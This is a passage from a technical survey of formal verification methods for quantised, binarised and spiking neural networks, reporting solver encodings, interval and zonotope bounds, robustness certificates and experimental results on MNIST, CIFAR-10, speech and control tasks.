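| 9 | 5 h 34 min | 0.4% | 0.4% | 94.3% |
| 10 | 8 h 58 min | 0.4% | 0.4% | 95.5% |

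At 6 bits, Reluplex proved 223 images robust, but 61 of those proofs were false for the quantised network. Most of the 61 are probably images that the 6-bit network misclassifies anyway, a problem that an ordinary accuracy test would have exposed. The network classified only 73.4% of the images correctly without an attack, compared with 94.7% for the original, and was robust on 69.7%. If all the robust images were also classified correctly, as the paper's comparison of the two figures implies, only 3.7% were classified correctly but vulnerable to attack.

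The higher precisions are more worrying. At 8 bits, seven proofs still fail even though accuracy is within three percentage points of the original, and at 10 bits one fails. These counts are small and come from one small network. The true rates could be higher, because the 56 missing images were presumably the harder ones. Some images were robust at 7 bits but attackable at 9 and 10, so trained networks can also lose robustness as precision increases, as in the rounding example.

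Gradient-based search for attacks, the usual way to test robustness, found every attack on the 10-bit network but missed about a tenth of those on the 7-bit one. The rounding function is flat almost everywhere, so its gradient gives the search little guidance.

Giacobbe and colleagues also tried a convolutional network with 2,238 neurons and 98.56% accuracy. At 6 bits they proved robustness for 99% of the images they tested, in a median of 3 hours 39 minutes. At 7 bits and above, every attempt timed out. Reluplex failed on the real-valued version too, because of numerical instability.

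Their last experiment was about fairness. They trained a network on records of 1,000 students to predict a mathematics score between 0 and 100 from features such as gender, parents' education and lunch plan. The formula contains two copies of the network, one for each of two students who differ only in gender, and the solver checks whether their predicted scores can differ by more than a given amount. Raising that amount until no such pair exists gives the largest possible gap. It was 15 points at 9 and 10 bits, 16 at 8 bits, 17 at 7 and 22 at 6, while the average prediction error stayed between 4.1 and 4.6 points. An engineer looking only at the average error would not have noticed that quantisation made the bias worse. The features are few and discrete, so trying every pair of students would probably have worked as well, but the example shows that the method can handle rules that compare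 two runs of a network.

### Removing cases before the solver starts

Henzinger and colleagues tried to speed up this method in the paper that contains the PSPACE-hardness theorem. Their test network has the same layout as the 890-neuron classifier, with 52,650 parameters and 6-bit numbers.

Before calling the solver, Henzinger and colleagues' program computes an interval for every unit using the quantised arithmetic. Before clamping, a unit's value can be below zero, above the ceiling or in between. If the interval runs from 5 to 40 and the ceiling is 63, the clamp never changes the value and the formula can leave it out. If the whole interval lies below zero, the unit always outputs zero. Henzinger and colleagues call this dead-branch removal. The program also uses the intervals to shorten the bit strings, and replaces repeated multiplications with shifts, which take less computation.

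The gains grew with the size of the allowed change. When each pixel could change by one level, the share of MNIST images solved rose from 92.9% to 100%. At four levels, the largest radius tested, it rose from 1.0% to 55.7%. On Fashion-MNIST, which has pictures of clothing in the same format, it rose from zero to 40.9% at four levels. The baseline in these comparisons already used a newer solver for the underlying true-or-false formulas. With the older solver, the baseline solved 63.6% of images at one level and none at larger radii.

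Henzinger and colleagues then switched off one improvement at a time. With everything on, the program solved 318 MNIST instances. Without dead-branch removal it solved 88, and without the interval analysis 107. Switching off either the shorter bit strings or the simpler multiplications reduced the total by only two or three. Nearly all the benefit therefore came from intervals and the cases they rule out, which conventional verifiers also rely on, and very little came from bit-specific techniques.

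### Integer programming

For a quantised network, the MILP method described earlier must also encode rounding. In one encoding, used in *QVIP* (2022), the number of variables per unit grows with the number of values the unit can output. An unsigned 8-bit unit needs on the order of 257 variables.

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Efficient Verification of Quantized Neural Networks*, found a more compact encoding. If $z$ is the value before rounding and $y$ the integer after it, two inequalities are enough:

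$$y - z \le 0.5, \qquad z - y \le 0.5 - \varepsilon.$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$ makes the second inequality strict, so exactly one integer fits. The clamp uses one maximum and one minimum, each encoded with a pair of 0-or-1 variables, so the number of these variables per unit no longer depends on the number of bits. These inequalities round halves up, so the encoding would need a small correction for a device that rounds halves to the nearest even integer.

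EQV was the first tool to model exactly how PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, quantises networks. It uses gradients to search for an attack, treating the rounding step as if it had a slope of 1. It also computes bounds on every unit, and passes the undecided images and those bounds to the integer-programming solver. On a network with two hidden layers of 100 units, with a radius of four brightness levels and a limit of five minutes per image, QVIP timed out on all 100 images and EQV on three. The comparison is only rough because QVIP supports a simpler form of quantisation, so the two tools worked on slightly different networks.

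The largest network that Huang and colleagues tested has two hidden layers of 512 units and about 670,000 parameters. With half an hour per image, EQV behaved as follows:

| Radius in brightness levels | Proved robust | Attack found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 88% | 1% | 11% |
| 8 | 16% | 2% | 82% |
| 12 | 1% | 7% | 92% |
| 16 | 0% | 22% | 78% |

Running 20 threads in parallel improved the results by less than 10%. Smaller networks gave much better results. On a network with one hidden layer of 100 units, EQV proved 89% of the images robust at radius 8 and left none undecided.

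Huang and colleagues also verified the real-valued originals of four of the smaller networks. Verification left a larger share of cases undecided for the quantised versions, which they take as a sign that verifying quantised networks may be harder. The originals resisted attacks better below a certain attack radius, but the quantised versions resisted them better above it.

### One-bit networks

In binarised networks, the most extreme form of quantised network, every weight and usually every activation is +1 or −1. The product of two such numbers is +1 if they agree and −1 otherwise. The output of a unit with 100 inputs and no added constant therefore depends only on whether at least 50 inputs agree with their weights. A program can write this condition in true-or-false logic and pass the formula for the whole network to a SAT solver, which decides whether it can be satisfied. Two groups,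 led by Nina Narodytska and Chih-Hong Cheng, introduced this method in 2018. Cheng's group also shortened the formulas by sharing partial sums between units with several weights in common.

Kai Jia and Martin Rinard pointed out in 2020 that verification had scaled worse for binarised networks than for real-valued ones, even though each value in a binarised network is a single bit. They changed the training to produce networks that SAT solvers handle more easily. Henzinger and colleagues add that binarised networks are not very common in practice, and the method does not extend to more bits.

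The traffic-sign classifiers in Ladner and colleagues' 2026 competition are of this kind, and no tool completed a proof for any of them. They have between 905,000 and 1.7 million parameters and up to 12,000 input values. Most of the competing tools compute bounds on real numbers, and the sign function is close to the worst case for them. It jumps from −1 to +1 at zero, so if a unit's input could be negative or positive, an interval bound on its output has to cover everything from −1 to +1. After a layer or two with many such units, the bounds hold little information. Nobody seems to have published results for a dedicated SAT method on these classifiers, so it is hard to say how much of the failure is due to the tools.

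### Training networks to be easy to certify

Intervals are the crudest bounds for real-valued networks, but they suit integer arithmetic well. Rounding and clamping never reverse the order of two numbers, so a program can apply them to the two ends of an interval without loosening the bounds. For example, if a sum lies between 35 and 50 and the device drops the lowest three bits, the result lies between 4 and 6. The finer linear bounds lose some precision because rounded values rise in steps.

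*Quantization-aware Interval Bound Propagation for Training Certifiably Robust Quantized Neural Networks* (Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues, 2022) uses this property both to verify networks and to train them. During training, the program passes an interval through the quantised network for each picture and adjusts the weights until the lowest possible score of the right class is above the highest possible score of every other class. Because rounding has no useful gradient, the program ignores it when computing gradients but includes it when computing the bounds.

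To verify a finished network, the program combines these intervals with a search for attacks and branch-and-bound on the input region. This method is complete for a quantised network because the region contains finitely many inputs, so repeated splitting eventually leaves single inputs, for which the bounds are exact. In real arithmetic, the splitting may never end. The whole procedure runs on a graphics card, whereas the solver-based methods cannot.

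Results on simple images are much better than those of the earlier solvers. An 8-bit convolutional network for MNIST reached 99.2% accuracy, and 95.6% of all test images were both correctly classified and provably robust at radius 4, with a limit of 20 seconds per image. Henzinger and colleagues had certified about half their sample at that radius. On Fashion-MNIST, the corresponding figures were 86.3% and 59.8%.

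This success comes mainly from the training. Splitting barely reduced the share of MNIST images that the program left undecided at radius 4, from 3.51% to 3.47%. The method is of little use to an engineer who wants to verify an already trained network.

It also performed poorly on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs. With one training setting, the network reached 83.1% accuracy but no images could be certified. With another, 34.1% were certified at radius 1, but accuracy fell to 39.6%. Real-valued networks show a similar trade-off, but Lechner and colleagues found a cause specific to quantised ones. During training, the ends of the intervals often hit the limits of the number format. Values beyond those limits are clamped to a constant, so the gradient is zero and the network stops learning. They suggest number formats whose range adapts to the intervals.

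### Verifying the program

Sena and colleagues started from the source code that runs the network. Their tool uses model checking, a method that turns a program into a logical formula and searches for a run that violates a stated condition. The user adds one instruction to specify the possible inputs and another to specify what must be true of the output. Lookup tables replace functions such as the sigmoid, which many verifiers cannot handle. The tool works on both fixed-point and floating-point code.

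They report results for 52 test cases, and verified networks with hundreds of neurons in less than an hour. These networks are smaller than those EQV handles, but there is less room for error between the proof and the device because the code itself describes the arithmetic. The encodings described above assume that somebody has correctly written down how the device rounds and clamps. Interval analysis was again one of the steps that made verification practical.

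### Reusing a proof for the real-valued network

All of these methods verify the quantised network from scratch. If an engineer has already proved a rule for the real-valued network, they may only need to show that the quantised network stays close to the real-valued one.

Let $y_k$ be the original network's score for class $k$ and $\hat y_k$ the quantised network's score. Suppose that no score differs by more than $d$ for any input in the region, so that $|\hat y_k - y_k| \le d$. For the winning class $c$ and any other class $j$,

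$$\hat y_c - \hat y_j \;\ge\; (y_c - d) - (y_j + d) \;=\; (y_c - y_j) - 2d.$$

The decision therefore survives quantisation if the original margin $y_c - y_j$ is above $2d$ throughout the region. A margin of 0.9 is enough to guarantee this when $d = 0.4$, but not when $d = 0.5$. The decision may still survive in the second case, because the two scores may not both move by the full $d$ in the unfavourable directions.

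Existing verifiers can check this condition with one constant changed in the rule, so that they prove $y_c - y_j > 2d$ instead of $y_c - y_j > 0$. For a controller whose output must stay within a band, the engineer narrows the band by $d$ at each edge. The margin must hold over the whole region, not just at the original picture, and the stored weights must be the ones verified, with no flipped bits.

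The difficulty is finding a small enough $d$. Computing the two networks' output ranges separately and subtracting them gives a loose bound. If each network's output lies between 0 and 10, subtraction gives a range of −10 to 10 for the difference, even if the networks are identical. *QEBVerif* (Zhang, Song and Sun, 2022) instead tracks the difference itself from layer to layer. If the resulting bound is still too loose, the tool encodes both networks in a single MILP problem and uses a solver to check whether the difference can exceed the limit. The combination is sound and, given enough time, complete.

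The experiments covered aircraft collision-avoidance networks from ACAS Xu and MNIST classifiers, quantised to between 4 and 10 bits. The method's fast first stage proved 60% of the tasks, and adding the solver, with an hour allowed per task, raised this to almost 89%. Only the first stage was run on the largest network, which has 4,890 neurons and almost four million parameters. At 8 bits, this stage proved 27 of 150 tasks, taking about four and a half minutes per task.

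Two details limit what these results show about the margin rule. The error limits for MNIST ranged from 1 to 8, so by the rule above the original network would need margins of 2 to 16. For classifiers, Zhang and colleagues bounded only the score of the predicted class, but the rule also requires bounds for the rival classes, because a decision can change when a rival's score rises. Repeating the analysis for each class would supply those bounds but take more computation.

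*Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (Debbas, Goubault and Putot, 2026) gives the newest bounds. A zonotope is a shape described by a centre and a list of independent disturbances, each between −1 and 1, and it records which values depend on the same disturbance. Debbas and colleagues treat rounding and clamping as one step with a single new disturbance. While a value stays within the number format's range, the step adds an error of at most one half. Where clamping may also occur, they derive the narrowest sloping band that contains the step's whole staircase-shaped graph.

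They compared their best practical version with the first stage of QEBVerif on ten ACAS Xu networks, around a single input point. The figures are the average width of the computed error interval, over 6, 8 and 10 bits:

| Radius (in 1/256 of a unit) | Debbas and colleagues | QEBVerif, first stage |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.4 | 8.5 |
| 6 | 4.7 | 14.9 |
| 13 | 111.9 | 74.0 |
| 19 | 326.5 | 194.4 |
| 26 | 705.6 | 435.0 |

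If an interval is centred on zero, $d$ is half its width, so the margin has to exceed the full width. Some networks might meet this condition at a radius of 3, but no realistic margin would be large enough at a radius of 26.

These large widths come mostly from looseness in the method. At a radius of 19, going from 6 to 10 bits changed Debbas and colleagues' bounds by less than 0.3%, although the real quantisation error must have shrunk considerably. Their method analyses the original and quantised networks separately, so it counts uncertainty about the input twice, and this soon outweighs the rounding error. Neither they nor Zhang and colleagues compare their bounds with verified margins, so nobody knows how many existing proofs the rule would save. The rule looks most useful for small regions and for 8 bits or more.

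A weaker guarantee may be easier to get. *SimCert* (2026) offers probabilistic certificates that a compressed network behaves like its original. Such a certificate may not cover rare inputs, which may be acceptable for a photo app but less so if an attacker can choose the input.

### Which conventional methods carry over

Interval bounds and splitting of the input region both carry over unchanged to quantised networks, where splitting is also guaranteed to finish. Counterexamples are as easy to check as they are for conventional networks.

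Rounding requires an extra integer variable for each unit in MILP, and it adds an error of up to one half per unit to the sloping bounds that the best conventional verifiers propagate. This error is minor at 8 bits but can build up over many layers at 4 bits. Clamping is easier to handle because two ReLUs can reproduce it exactly. Huang and colleagues used this to run quantised networks through Marabou, an existing verifier.

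Splitting on the sign of each ReLU is a complete verification method for conventional ReLU networks but not for quantised ones. In a quantised network, fixing all the signs leaves a step function instead of a linear function, so the verifier still needs integer programming, a bit-vector solver or further splitting of the inputs.

The sizes reached so far differ a good deal:

| Work | Arithmetic | Parameters | Result on that network |
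|---|---|---|---|
| Henzinger and colleagues | 6 bits | 52,650 | 55.7% of MNIST images settled at radius 4 |
| Huang and colleagues | 8 bits | 670,000 | 89% of MNIST images settled at radius 4 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 8 bits | 4 million | 27 of 150 error bounds proved |
| Ladner and colleagues, winning tool | Real numbers | 138 million | All 18 rules proved |

Among the networks in the table with robustness proofs, the largest conventional one is about 200 times the size of the largest quantised one. Factors other than integer arithmetic contribute to this gap. Some of the 18 rules for the large network let only a single pixel change, and its verifier had benefited from years of competition and tuning for graphics cards, while the robustness tools for quantised networks date from 2020 to 2023 and ran mostly on ordinary processors. Huang and colleagues made a fairer comparison by testing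 four networks in both forms, and found the quantised versions harder to verify, but by far less than a factor of 200. Much of the gap probably exists because so little work has gone into tools for quantised networks. Still, no published method is currently likely to prove an 8-bit network of several million parameters robust unless the network was trained for that purpose, and for quantised language models only tests are available.

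## Solver experiments on spiking networks

A unit in a quantised network has one value for each input image. At each time step, a spiking neuron has a membrane potential and either fires or stays silent, so a verifier needs two variables per neuron per step.

### Two neurons over three steps

Take the neuron from the introduction, with a leak factor of 0.5, a threshold of 1 and one input of weight 0.6. Its spikes feed a second neuron with the same leak and threshold through a weight of 1. Let $x_t$ be the input spike at step $t$, $u_t$ and $v_t$ the two potentials before any reset, and $a_t$ and $b_t$ the spikes of the first and second neuron. Over three steps, the constraints are

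$$\begin{aligned}
u_1 &= 0.6x_1, & v_1 &= a_1,\\
u_2 &= 0.5u_1(1-a_1)+0.6x_2, & v_2 &= 0.5v_1(1-b_1)+a_2,\\
u_3 &= 0.5u_2(1-a_2)+0.6x_3, & v_3 &= 0.5v_2(1-b_2)+a_3,
\end{aligned}$$

$$a_t = 1 \iff u_t \ge 1, \qquad b_t = 1 \iff v_t \ge 1 \qquad (t=1,2,3).$$

The factor $(1-a_1)$ resets the potential to zero after a spike. This creates a product of two unknowns, which a linear solver can't handle directly, but $a_1$ can only be 0 or 1, so the solver can treat the two cases separately. Six such decisions for two neurons give up to 64 spike patterns.

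Suppose the original input has spikes at steps 1 and 3, and the rule is that the second neuron stays silent. If an attacker can flip one input bit, the verifier adds the constraint $|x_1-1|+|x_2|+|x_3-1|\le 1$ and the negated rule $b_1+b_2+b_3\ge 1$. The solver finds a violation by adding a spike at step 2, which takes $u_3$ to 1.05 and makes both neurons fire. If the attacker can only move one spike by one step, the possible inputs are 0, 1, 1 and 1, 1, 0. The first neuron's potential then never exceeds 0.9, and the rule holds. A robustness claim for a spiking network therefore needs to specify whether an attacker can add spikes or only move them.

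### Bounding a neuron that jumps

Most conventional verifiers rely on the ReLU being continuous and piecewise linear. If a ReLU's input lies within 0.01 of the bend, linear bounds on its output are off by at most 0.01, so the bounds tighten as the input range shrinks. A spiking neuron's output jumps at its threshold, much like the sign function in binarised networks, so narrowing the input range doesn't tighten the bounds until the whole range falls on one side of the threshold. The reset adds a second jump, and uncertainty about whether it happened carries over into later time steps.

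Liang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Robust Spiking Neural Network Against Adversarial Perturbation*, adapted bound propagation to the jumps that occur when spiking neurons fire. Their interval method, S-IBP, computes a lower limit $m^l$ and an upper limit $m^u$ for each neuron's potential and compares both with the threshold $\theta$. The neuron does not fire if both limits are below $\theta$, and it fires if neither is. If $\theta$ lies between them, the spike could be 0 or 1, and the potential left for the next step could be anywhere from $\min(0, m^l)$ to $\theta$.

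S-CROWN, their finer method, bounds the spike $s$ by a linear function of the potential $m$. It uses one of two pairs of lines, depending on which side of the threshold has more of the range:

$$0 \le s \le \frac{m-m^l}{\theta-m^l} \quad\text{or}\quad \frac{m-\theta}{m^u-\theta}\le s\le 1.$$

With a threshold of 1 and a potential between 0.4 and 1.2, most of the range lies below the threshold, so the first pair applies. At a potential of 0.9 the neuron does not fire, but the bound allows a spike value of up to 0.83. This slack accumulates over the layers, as it does in a conventional network, but in a spiking network it also accumulates over time.

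Liang and colleagues used the bounds to train networks that are harder to attack. The networks ran for ten steps, but computing bounds for only three during training worked best, probably because the bounds became too loose over longer runs. Even so, each pass through the data took 7.7 times as long as in ordinary training. On a convolutional network for MNIST, robust training reduced the error rate under the strongest gradient-based attack from 50.7% to 13.0%, but raised the error rate without an attack from 0.3% to 4.0%. The gains were smaller on Fashion-MNIST, where the error rate fell from 52.3% to 34.3% under the strongest attack but rose from 19.7% to 22.0% under the weakest.

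These are attack results on 300 images per dataset, and the researchers acknowledge that their method can't guarantee robustness against every set of spike flips within a budget. Its bounds cover only flips to input bits chosen in advance. For digits recorded by an event camera, the training program randomly picked about 12 of 2,312 bits at each step, from more than $10^{31}$ possible sets. A verifier could cover every set at once by assuming that the attacker flips the bits most damaging to each first-layer neuron, but the bounds would be even looser.

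### SMT solvers and latency coding

SMT solvers suit spiking networks better, since they already split problems into cases. In 2023 Soham Banerjee and colleagues published an SMT encoding for the robustness of spiking networks. The encoding describes the neurons by linear constraints over real numbers and lets an attacker flip a limited number of input spikes. It was very slow, even on small networks.

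Seong, Kim and Ko (2024), in *Towards Efficient Formal Verification of Spiking Neural Network*, tried to speed up verification by switching from rate coding to latency coding. The network predicts the class whose output neuron fires first. Each pixel fires exactly once, so an attacker can move spikes but can't add or remove them, and the budget limits the total number of time steps they move. The neurons don't leak, which makes them easier to train.

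The comparison of the two codes used 14 images from each dataset and networks with ten hidden neurons, five time steps and a budget of one. Times are averages per image.

| Method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Rate coding, SMT solver | 14 attacks found (3,657 s) | 1 attack found (97,000 s), 13 timeouts after more than 150,000 s |
| Latency coding, SMT solver | 11 proofs (2,660 s), 3 attacks found (1,616 s) | 3 proofs (3,074 s), 11 attacks found (1,716 s) |
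| Latency coding, direct enumeration | Same verdicts, 0.16 s per proof | Same verdicts, 0.18 s per proof |

The solver needed about 17,000 seconds, or almost five hours, for each MNIST proof on a network with 20 hidden neurons and latency coding. Its running time grew exponentially with the number of time steps.

None of these networks classified well. Seong and colleagues report accuracies of 52% to 67% for the rate-coded models and 70% to 80% for the latency-coded ones, though elsewhere they give 59% for a latency-coded network with ten hidden neurons. The quantised MNIST classifiers in the previous section mostly exceeded 90%. The two codes also require differently trained networks, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the code.

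Seong and colleagues attribute the speed-up to latency coding giving an attacker fewer options. They proved that latency coding permits exponentially fewer inputs than rate coding when there are at least eight time steps and the budget grows with the size of the input. But the experiment used five steps and a budget of one. If all 784 pixels are inputs, rate coding allows 3,920 single flips, and latency coding allows at most 1,568 single shifts. This 2.5-fold difference can hardly explain a difference of about 50-fold in solver times on Fashion-MNIST. A more likely reason is that a rate-coded neuron can fire at any combination of steps, whereas the latency encoding needs only the time of each neuron's first spike.

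### What direct enumeration proves

The enumeration in the last row of the table runs the network on every permitted input, without a solver, and checks whether the decision ever changes. With a budget of one, each of the 784 spikes can move one step earlier or one step later, so at most 1,568 runs are needed. Most digits probably need far fewer, because black background pixels fire at the last step and can only move earlier.

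For that set of inputs, enumeration gives as good a proof as a solver does, and in one respect a better one, because it checks what the program actually computes while the solver reasons about exact real numbers. An engineer could run the enumeration on a deterministic chip and get a practically sound verdict without specifying the chip's arithmetic. Enumeration would also have settled the rate-coded cases that timed out after 150,000 seconds, since a budget of one flip needs only 3,920 runs for a given set of input spikes.

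Checking time rises steeply with the budget. A budget of two allows about 1.23 million inputs. For a network with 512 hidden neurons and 256 steps, checking an MNIST image took about five seconds with a budget of one and 1,752 seconds with a budget of two. A budget of three would allow about 640 million inputs and take more than ten days per image at the same speed. The published pseudocode generates only shifts that add up to exactly the budget, so a guarantee for "up to two" also needs the run with a budget of one, which Seong and colleagues carried out.

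Even an attacker with a budget of two is very weak. With 256 steps, moving one spike by one step is roughly equivalent to changing one pixel by one brightness level. The attackers in the experiments on quantised networks could change all 784 pixels at once, which gives about $10^{374}$ possible pictures at a radius of one level. The 0.16-second proofs are fast because there are so few inputs to check, so they aren't evidence that verifiers have become better at handling spikes.

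### Rare failures in a speech classifier

Enumeration is still useful when the change an engineer cares about is small. Dikmen (2026), in *Aggregate accuracy conceals concentrated temporal vulnerability in a spiking speech classifier*, applied it to a network with 3.3 million parameters that recognises 35 spoken commands. The input is a grid of spike counts from a model of the inner ear, with 140 frequency bands and time bins of 5 milliseconds. For each of 100 recordings, Dikmen tried every possible move of one count to a neighbouring time bin and kept all 725,070 predictions.

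The network classified 84 recordings correctly before any change. Expected accuracy after a random move was slightly higher, at 84.54%, because 9,031 moves corrected a wrong answer and only 5,157 made a right answer wrong. But 13 of the 84 recordings had at least one move that made the answer wrong. For the other 71, the enumeration proves that no single move of this kind changes the answer.

Five recordings accounted for 93% of the harmful moves, while another had only one harmful move among 6,941. Dikmen found no significant difference between early and late parts of the recordings, so the weakness seems to depend more on the recording than on the moment of speech. A low winning margin was a useful warning sign, since 12 of the 13 vulnerable recordings were in the quarter with the smallest margins. The exception was the recording with a single harmful move.

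Testing would probably have missed several of the 13. Trying 100 random moves per recording would find 7.6 of them on average. The gradient-guided searches found seven or eight with the same number of trials, and ten or eleven with ten times as many.

Similar accuracy doesn't imply similar robustness either. Dikmen ran the same kind of test on two smaller networks that differed only in their random starting point. Their accuracies were 72.3% and 72.5%, but one network's answer changed 5.2 times as often as the other's. These tests all covered only a single move. Allowing two would take roughly 26 million runs per recording on the larger network.

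### Certificates for randomly coded pictures

A guarantee for random rate coding must account for the random draws. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Rate Encoded Spiking Neural Networks*, Mukhoty, AlQuabeh and colleagues (2024) noticed that this randomness resembles randomised smoothing, a method that adds noise to a conventional classifier's input and uses the average prediction. Small changes to a picture only slightly change the probability of each set of spikes, so they can't shift the average prediction much.

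Let $p_a$ be the average score of the winning class over all random codings and $p_b$ that of the runner-up. Let $\|\delta\|_1$ be the total change to the picture, added up over all pixels, with brightness running from 0 to 1. For a network with a single time step, the averaged decision stays the same if

$$\|\delta\|_1 < \frac{p_a-p_b}{2}.$$

For $T$ steps, Mukhoty and colleagues divide this radius by $T\,3^{T-1}$, which is 108 when $T$ is four. The largest radius they can certify with four steps is about 0.0046, just enough to change a single pixel by one level on the usual 256-level scale. With five steps, the largest radius is less than a third of a level, so it covers no image on that scale except the original.

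This rapid shrinkage seems to come from the proof and not from the networks. Coding a picture with $T$ random bits per pixel is the same as coding a picture $T$ times as large, in which every pixel appears $T$ times, with one random bit each. The one-step result applies to the enlarged picture, where the total change is $T\|\delta\|_1$. That gives

$$\|\delta\|_1 < \frac{p_a-p_b}{2T},$$

so for four steps the radius can reach 0.125, or 31 brightness levels, instead of one. Mukhoty and colleagues themselves suggest that a tighter constant may exist.

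They certified correct decisions for 37.0% of CIFAR-10 images and 24.5% of images from a 100-class subset of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, at a radius that their formula puts at just over one level. The ImageNet network has 34 layers, far more than any spiking network a solver has handled. With the tighter formula, the same estimates of $p_a$ would certify those images for a total change of 28 levels.

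The guarantee is weaker than a solver's proof in two ways. It is based on 100 random runs per image, which leaves up to a 1% chance that a certificate is wrong. It also applies to the average over all codings, whereas a chip may run only one. Near the edge of the certified region, individual runs might give the correct class only slightly more than half the time.

Rate coding also lowers accuracy on unaltered images. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary rate-coded network classified 79.6% of them correctly, compared with 92.2% for a network that receives the pixel values directly at every step. Under the strongest attack tested, the rate-coded network was more accurate, at 37.4% compared with 0.1%. Mukhoty, AlQuabeh and Gu (2025), in *Improving Generalization and Robustness in SNNs through Signed Rate Encoding*, identify the coding noise as a key reason for both differences.

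### Spiking controllers

Controllers are much smaller than image classifiers and take only a few sensor readings as input, so solvers have a better chance of verifying them. In *Configuring Safe Spiking Neural Controllers for Cyber-Physical Systems through Formal Verification*, Gupta, Ghosh and colleagues (2024) converted conventional ReLU controllers into spiking ones and asked how many time steps these need to stay within a safe output range.

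Neurons in the spiking controller can send spikes with whole-number values. If the input adds 4.6 to a neuron's potential at each step and the threshold is 1, the neuron sends 4 and keeps 0.6. At the next step its potential is 5.2, so it sends 5 and keeps 0.2. The average output is 4 after one step, 4.5 after two and exactly 4.6 after five. More steps generally bring the spiking controller closer to the original, but it has to finish them within its control period.

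The researchers used a MILP encoding close to the one for quantised networks, but with the variables for each ReLU and each rounding repeated at every time step. The rule requires the controller's output to stay within the range that an existing tool had computed for the original controller.

| Controller | Outcome | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Linear inverted pendulum | Proved in 0.07 s | 10 |
| Double pendulum | Proved in 3.7 s | 6 |
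| Single pendulum | Outside the range | 4 to 20 |
| Cruise control, three hidden layers | Outside the range | 3 to 5 |
| Cruise control, five hidden layers | Outside the range | 3 to 5 |

A small average error did not guarantee that a controller's output stayed within the range. In an earlier trial with a looser accuracy target, the double-pendulum controller met the target after three steps, but its output could still leave the range, and it needed a fourth step to pass. Adding steps did not always help. The single-pendulum controller's highest possible output rose from −0.529 with 19 steps to −0.510 with 20, further above the limit of −0.543.

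A converted controller fails the test if its output goes even slightly outside the original controller's range, which has no safety margin built in, so failing does not necessarily mean the pendulum would fall. Passing does not show that the pendulum will stay upright either, because the model does not include the pendulum. Gupta and colleagues plan to add it in future work. Finding the failures took only 500 random simulations. Computing how far the output could stray was much slower, taking up to 6.6 hours for the larger cruise controller.

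Ankit Pradhan and colleagues did include the physical system in a 2023 study, using timed automata. A timed automaton is a finite-state machine with clocks, so it is well suited to describing neurons that wait, fire and recover. Elisabetta De Maria and colleagues had already modelled each neuron as a separate automaton that exchanges signals with the others. Researchers can use such models to check timing properties directly, for example whether a neuron always responds to a steady input. The drawback is that the number of states grows rapidly, as described earlier. Gupta and colleagues report that Pradhan's team also ran into this problem and proposed statistical checking for larger systems, which does not guarantee that a property holds for every input.

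### Networks that send only changes

Sigma-delta networks are related to spiking networks and are designed for video and other slowly changing inputs. Each neuron rounds its value and sends only the change. If the value goes from 5.2 to 5.3 to 7.9, the neuron rounds these to 5, 5 and 8 and sends 5, 0 and 3. The receiving neuron adds up these changes, so neurons don't need to send anything while the picture stays the same.

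*Modeling and Verification of Sigma Delta Neural Networks* (Das, 2025) encoded these networks for an SMT solver and tested them on short sequences of MNIST digits. The network classifies each frame, and a majority vote decides the class of the sequence. To count as robust, the network must keep the same majority decision when an attacker changes a limited number of frames, a limited number of pixels in each, and each pixel by a limited amount. The networks were 92% to 95% accurate, much more accurate than those in the SMT experiments on latency coding.

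In the simplest test, the program replaced missing frames with zeros. For sequences of 16 frames with up to 40% missing, the solver proved six of ten sequences robust and found counterexamples for the other four, taking 342 seconds on average. For 32 frames with the same share missing, eight of ten runs hit the one-hour limit. The easiest setting, four frames with 10% missing, tested nothing because the number of missing frames rounds to zero, so all ten sequences passed trivially.

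A solver may be the wrong tool for checking missing frames, because there are only 14,893 ways to drop up to six of 16 frames and a program could try them all. The network's equations allow an even faster method. The changes a neuron receives always add up to the sender's current rounded value, so each frame's output depends only on that frame, apart from a constant that depends on the frame number. A verifier could therefore analyse each frame separately and then count the votes, and its work would grow only linearly with the length of the sequence.

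Das uses the same cancellation to limit the accumulated values, which made the solver up to 3.5 times faster. As printed, the limits are valid only if no weight is negative. With weights of 1 and −1 and inputs between 0 and 1, they would force the weighted sum to be zero, although it can be anything from −1 to 1. A solver using the limits as printed could therefore return false proofs. The program may still handle negative weights correctly, because the number of proofs and counterexamples was the same with and without the limits wherever neither version timed out.

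### Neurons that fire at random

Biological neurons don't respond identically every time, and some researchers verify models that include this randomness. In *Probabilistic Modeling of Spiking Neural Networks with Contract-Based Verification*, Yao, De Maria and De Simone (2025) give each neuron a probability of firing that rises in steps with its potential. After a spike, the neuron can't fire at first, then fires with reduced probability for a while. A network of such neurons is a Markov chain, a system whose next state depends only on its current state and chance. The program PRISM can then compute the probability that the network meets a condition on its behavior over time, written in temporal logic.

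This makes it possible to check properties that local robustness can't express. In one circuit, two neurons receive the same constant input and inhibit each other. Yao and colleagues verified that, with probability 1, the second neuron eventually stops firing permanently while the first keeps firing. The check took 0.37 seconds. They plan to verify larger networks through contracts, which guarantee a property of a circuit's output if its input meets some assumption. If one circuit's guarantee matches the next one's assumption, they don't have to build the Markov chain for the whole network. So far the published checks cover single neurons and small circuits, and the logical conditions still have to be written by hand.

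CogSpike, mentioned in the discussion of complexity, tries to shrink the Markov chain instead. It replaces weights between −100 and 100 with whole numbers between −3 and 3 and rescales the thresholds. *A Formal Tool for Verification of Probabilistic Spiking Neural Networks* reports that this cuts the number of states by a factor of about 17 per neuron, or more than 80,000 for four neurons.

The smaller model can behave differently from the original. An input of weight 80 should fire a neuron with a threshold of 80, but after conversion the weight is 2 and the threshold is 3, so the neuron doesn't fire. Two inputs of weight 50 should not fire a neuron with a threshold of 120, but after conversion each weight is 2 and the threshold is 4, so the neuron fires. The paper proves that such errors can occur only within a range near the threshold, but this range grows with the number of inputs. For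 a neuron with ten inputs, it extends 167 units below the threshold, which is more than the largest single weight. One exact result is that a neuron in the converted model whose potential is below the threshold never fires once its input stops. Other results about the converted network don't automatically apply to the original.

These tools are mainly for studying small biological circuits, so it would be unfair to judge them by the size of the classifiers they can handle. Even with the smaller chains, the number of states grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

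### How large the verified networks are

Network size alone is a poor basis for comparison because the proofs cover very different sets of inputs. The weight counts below for the latency-coded networks assume that all 784 pixels are inputs.

| Work and method | Network | Steps | Inputs covered by one result |
|---|---|---|---|
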